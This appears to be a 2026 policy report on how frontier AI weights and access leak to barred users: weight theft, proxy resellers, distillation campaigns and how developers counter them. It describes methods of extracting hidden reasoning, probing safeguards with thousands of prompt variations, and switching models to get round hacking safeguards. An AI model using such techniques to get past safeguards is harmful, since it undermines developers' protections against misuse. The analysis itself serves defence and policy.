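The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but a popular service sends a lot of them. If 10,000 people each receive 100 short pieces of text a second, at about 4 bytes per piece, the service needs 32 megabits per second for answers. At that speed a thief could copy out the full model in less than six days, although using the whole connection would interrupt the service. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of the traffic would need about 58 days. A small government installation could run with a much tighter limit than a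 commercial data centre, and so could a host that kept the weights on machines separate from the public-facing ones.

Monitoring the network does not stop someone from carrying model weights out on a storage drive. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and Chinese engineers reportedly carried their training data to Malaysia on hard drives in 2025. Hosts therefore also have to search people and account for storage devices.

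### How secure are the developers?

The usual yardstick is a set of five security levels (SL) from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report distinguishes 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive was one of the report's authors. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop:

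| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A complicit host doesn't fit neatly into this table because it already has the access that an outside attacker would have to work for. If its government is helping, it also has a state's resources. Protecting weights from such a host probably requires SL5 measures, including some that assume the building's owner is hostile.

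Developers have publicly aimed lower. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard that included two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. It was meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That puts it at about SL3 or slightly below. Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, with SL4 for models that could carry out AI research almost without people. The blog ailabwatch objected that these were only recommendations and that nobody outside the company could hold it to them.

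Newer policies may have raised these targets. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers commit to stronger protection of weights as models become more dangerous. But a commitment is weak evidence of what protects a copy in a particular foreign data centre. SL5 is still some way from being established practice. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

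In a later report, RAND notes that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, which makes them easier to protect than research ideas that people remember and discuss. Each extra host reduces that advantage, because the weights are only as secure as the worst-protected copy.

### Has a partner ever passed on frontier weights?

There is no publicly known case of a frontier model's closed weights being diverted through a hosting partner. The lack of known cases is less reassuring for weights than it would be for chips, and a state that obtained a copy would have strong reason to keep it secret.

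Weights have leaked from less tightly controlled arrangements. In February 2023 Meta began vetting researchers who applied for access to its first Llama models and giving each approved applicant a copy of the weights. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

A case involving the French developer Mistral is closer to diversion by a partner. In January 2024, a model resembling one of Mistral's appeared on a public website. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. Developers could mark each host's copy differently, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. This would not recover the weights, but a cloud company that expected to be identified would have more reason to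 watch its staff.

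## Can access to a model be resold to barred users?

Yes, access is resold on a large scale. A person in China can use Anthropic's Claude models through an account that someone else opened, without a copy of the weights.

Usually the developer bars the user, not a government. US export controls have generally not restricted the use of hosted models, apart from the Commerce Department's short-lived order to Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Reselling access to barred users therefore usually breaks a contract, but isn't diversion in the strict sense of evading a state's controls. Resellers may still commit ordinary crimes, such as paying with stolen cards.

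### How barred users get in

A barred company's simplest route is to have a subsidiary in Singapore open an account for its engineers in Beijing. It can also go through a cloud provider or an aggregator, a service that offers many developers' models through one account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) warns that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. It adds that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

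Proxy services, also known as "transfer stations", specialise in reselling access to barred users. They open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards or other companies' stolen login keys, and pass their customers' requests to the model. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect customers' conversations.

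Some users may not know they are using a model they are barred from using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. If Anthropic is right, this customer used Claude without trying to evade the restrictions on access.

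### Why temporary access can have lasting value

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer typically works in four steps:

1. It writes a large number of questions or tasks in the areas it wants to improve.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. The developer discards the poor answers.
4. It trains the student to produce answers like the rest.

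Distillation has many legitimate uses. CNAS (2026) notes that developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that some sell tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Even if OpenAI had closed the researchers' account the next day, they would have kept the examples. Similarly, a customer who trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after losing access to the chips.

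The teacher's reasoning is more useful for training a student than its final answers. OpenAI trained copies of the same student on either full reasoning or summaries, and those trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning, and distillers try to make the model reveal it. The student is also unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards against misuse.

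### What the developers found

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange is one request and its answer:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure; the alleged shell reseller |
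| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | – | No figure; allegedly bought other users' conversations |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. In a separate letter to senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure is more than five times as high and covers an overlapping period. Traffic may have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

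Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It traced some to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

*OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google cited an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In July, OpenAI found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a "core cluster" of it to people working for Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 4,000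 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days.

The campaign against OpenAI sent only four prompts per user. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 each. A daily limit on each account might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected the campaign against OpenAI. A developer can find a campaign with so few prompts per user only by comparing many accounts.

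### How strong is the evidence?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. China's commerce ministry said in September that the US agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

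No court has tested these accusations, and outsiders cannot check the developers' logs. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for its accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the findings to argue for export controls. Still, three American developers have reported similar attacks, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that the companies it names could rebut it in detail.

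The agencies' advisory is less careful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but not to R1.

### What Washington has done

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to ASIS International. By July officials were threatening sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). US officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said the Chinese side was open to acting against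 intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. OpenAI asked Congress for legislation in November.

An Entity Listing would probably do little to stop distillation. It would not normally cover the use of a hosted model, and the chip rules already apply to every company based in China. BIS listed SenseTime in 2019 and Z.AI in January 2025, and if Anthropic is right, both later distilled Claude.

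### Checking customers and resellers

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places such as China. The rule blocks subsidiaries that declare their owners honestly, but not proxies with false papers or shell companies like the one MiniMax allegedly used.

Anthropic can also require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. Someone using a made-up identity fails this check, but a real person paid to lend their name may pass. Checking everyone more thoroughly would put off honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

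Developers could use stricter contracts to require authorised resellers, such as aggregators, to verify their customers, give each one a fixed number that the developer can see, and never sell customers' conversations. The numbers could let the developer spot coordinated use without learning every customer's name. But these contracts would not bind proxies that rely on stolen keys.

Sales of conversations are especially hard to stop. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations from intermediaries that had recorded them. The original user may have been an honest customer asking an ordinary question, which the developer would have had no reason to refuse. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

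### Banning accounts

A developer receives every request to its model, so it can investigate old traffic months later and refuse new requests immediately. A chip maker such as Nvidia can do neither, because it doesn't see the requests a server handles after it leaves the warehouse.

The drawback is that accounts are cheap to replace. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Suppose that each new account costs $10, that an average answer has 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and that the developer charges $25 per million tokens. (All three figures are illustrative.) Replacing the accounts would cost $50,000, while the answers in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost

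$$151\text{ million} \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1\text{ million}} \approx \$7.6\text{ million}$$

The ban would therefore add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the campaign. By comparison, losing one eight-chip server costs a smuggler at least $184,000 in chips at the Houston price.

Banning whole networks works better than banning single accounts, because the operator loses all its accounts at once. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI now removes thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. But a developer has to recognise that the accounts are linked, and it sees only part of the pattern when an operator spreads its traffic over several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about attacks, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

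### Making the answers less useful

Developers can also let suspicious users in but limit what the model reveals to them. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and newer versions stop new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

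An average of 0.2 per cent probably overstates the protection, because attackers don't keep using methods that fail. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 variations, most of which Claude rejected, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The developer has to find and block those few before the attacker collects much.

Honest users also lose access to the model's reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

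The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Unlike a ban, this gives operators no reason to open new accounts if they don't notice it. But honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and screening for rare offenders tends to produce many false alarms.

Strong safeguards at one company can also lead distillers to use another company's models. Z.AI allegedly tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

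### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The US agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

On the assumptions above, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens of answers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 50 times as many, so a distiller still needs much more text and a lot of computing power to build a base model. But a small amount of good reasoning can have a large effect late in training. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. Not every exchange became training data, since some served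 other purposes, such as grading answers or writing software.

Kratsios himself accepted that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That fits a middle view that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money but doesn't replace their own research.

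The best evidence so far comes from what happened when access became harder. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This suggests that Z.AI depended to some extent on answers from American models. It still released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model and which it says performs as well as models several times larger. Moonshot worried mainly about computing power, and expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad.

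The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, a day before OpenAI described its new defences against distillation, so either could have caused later delays. A Chinese developer with enough chips of its own would be a better test of the defences, because only the limits on distillation would slow it down.
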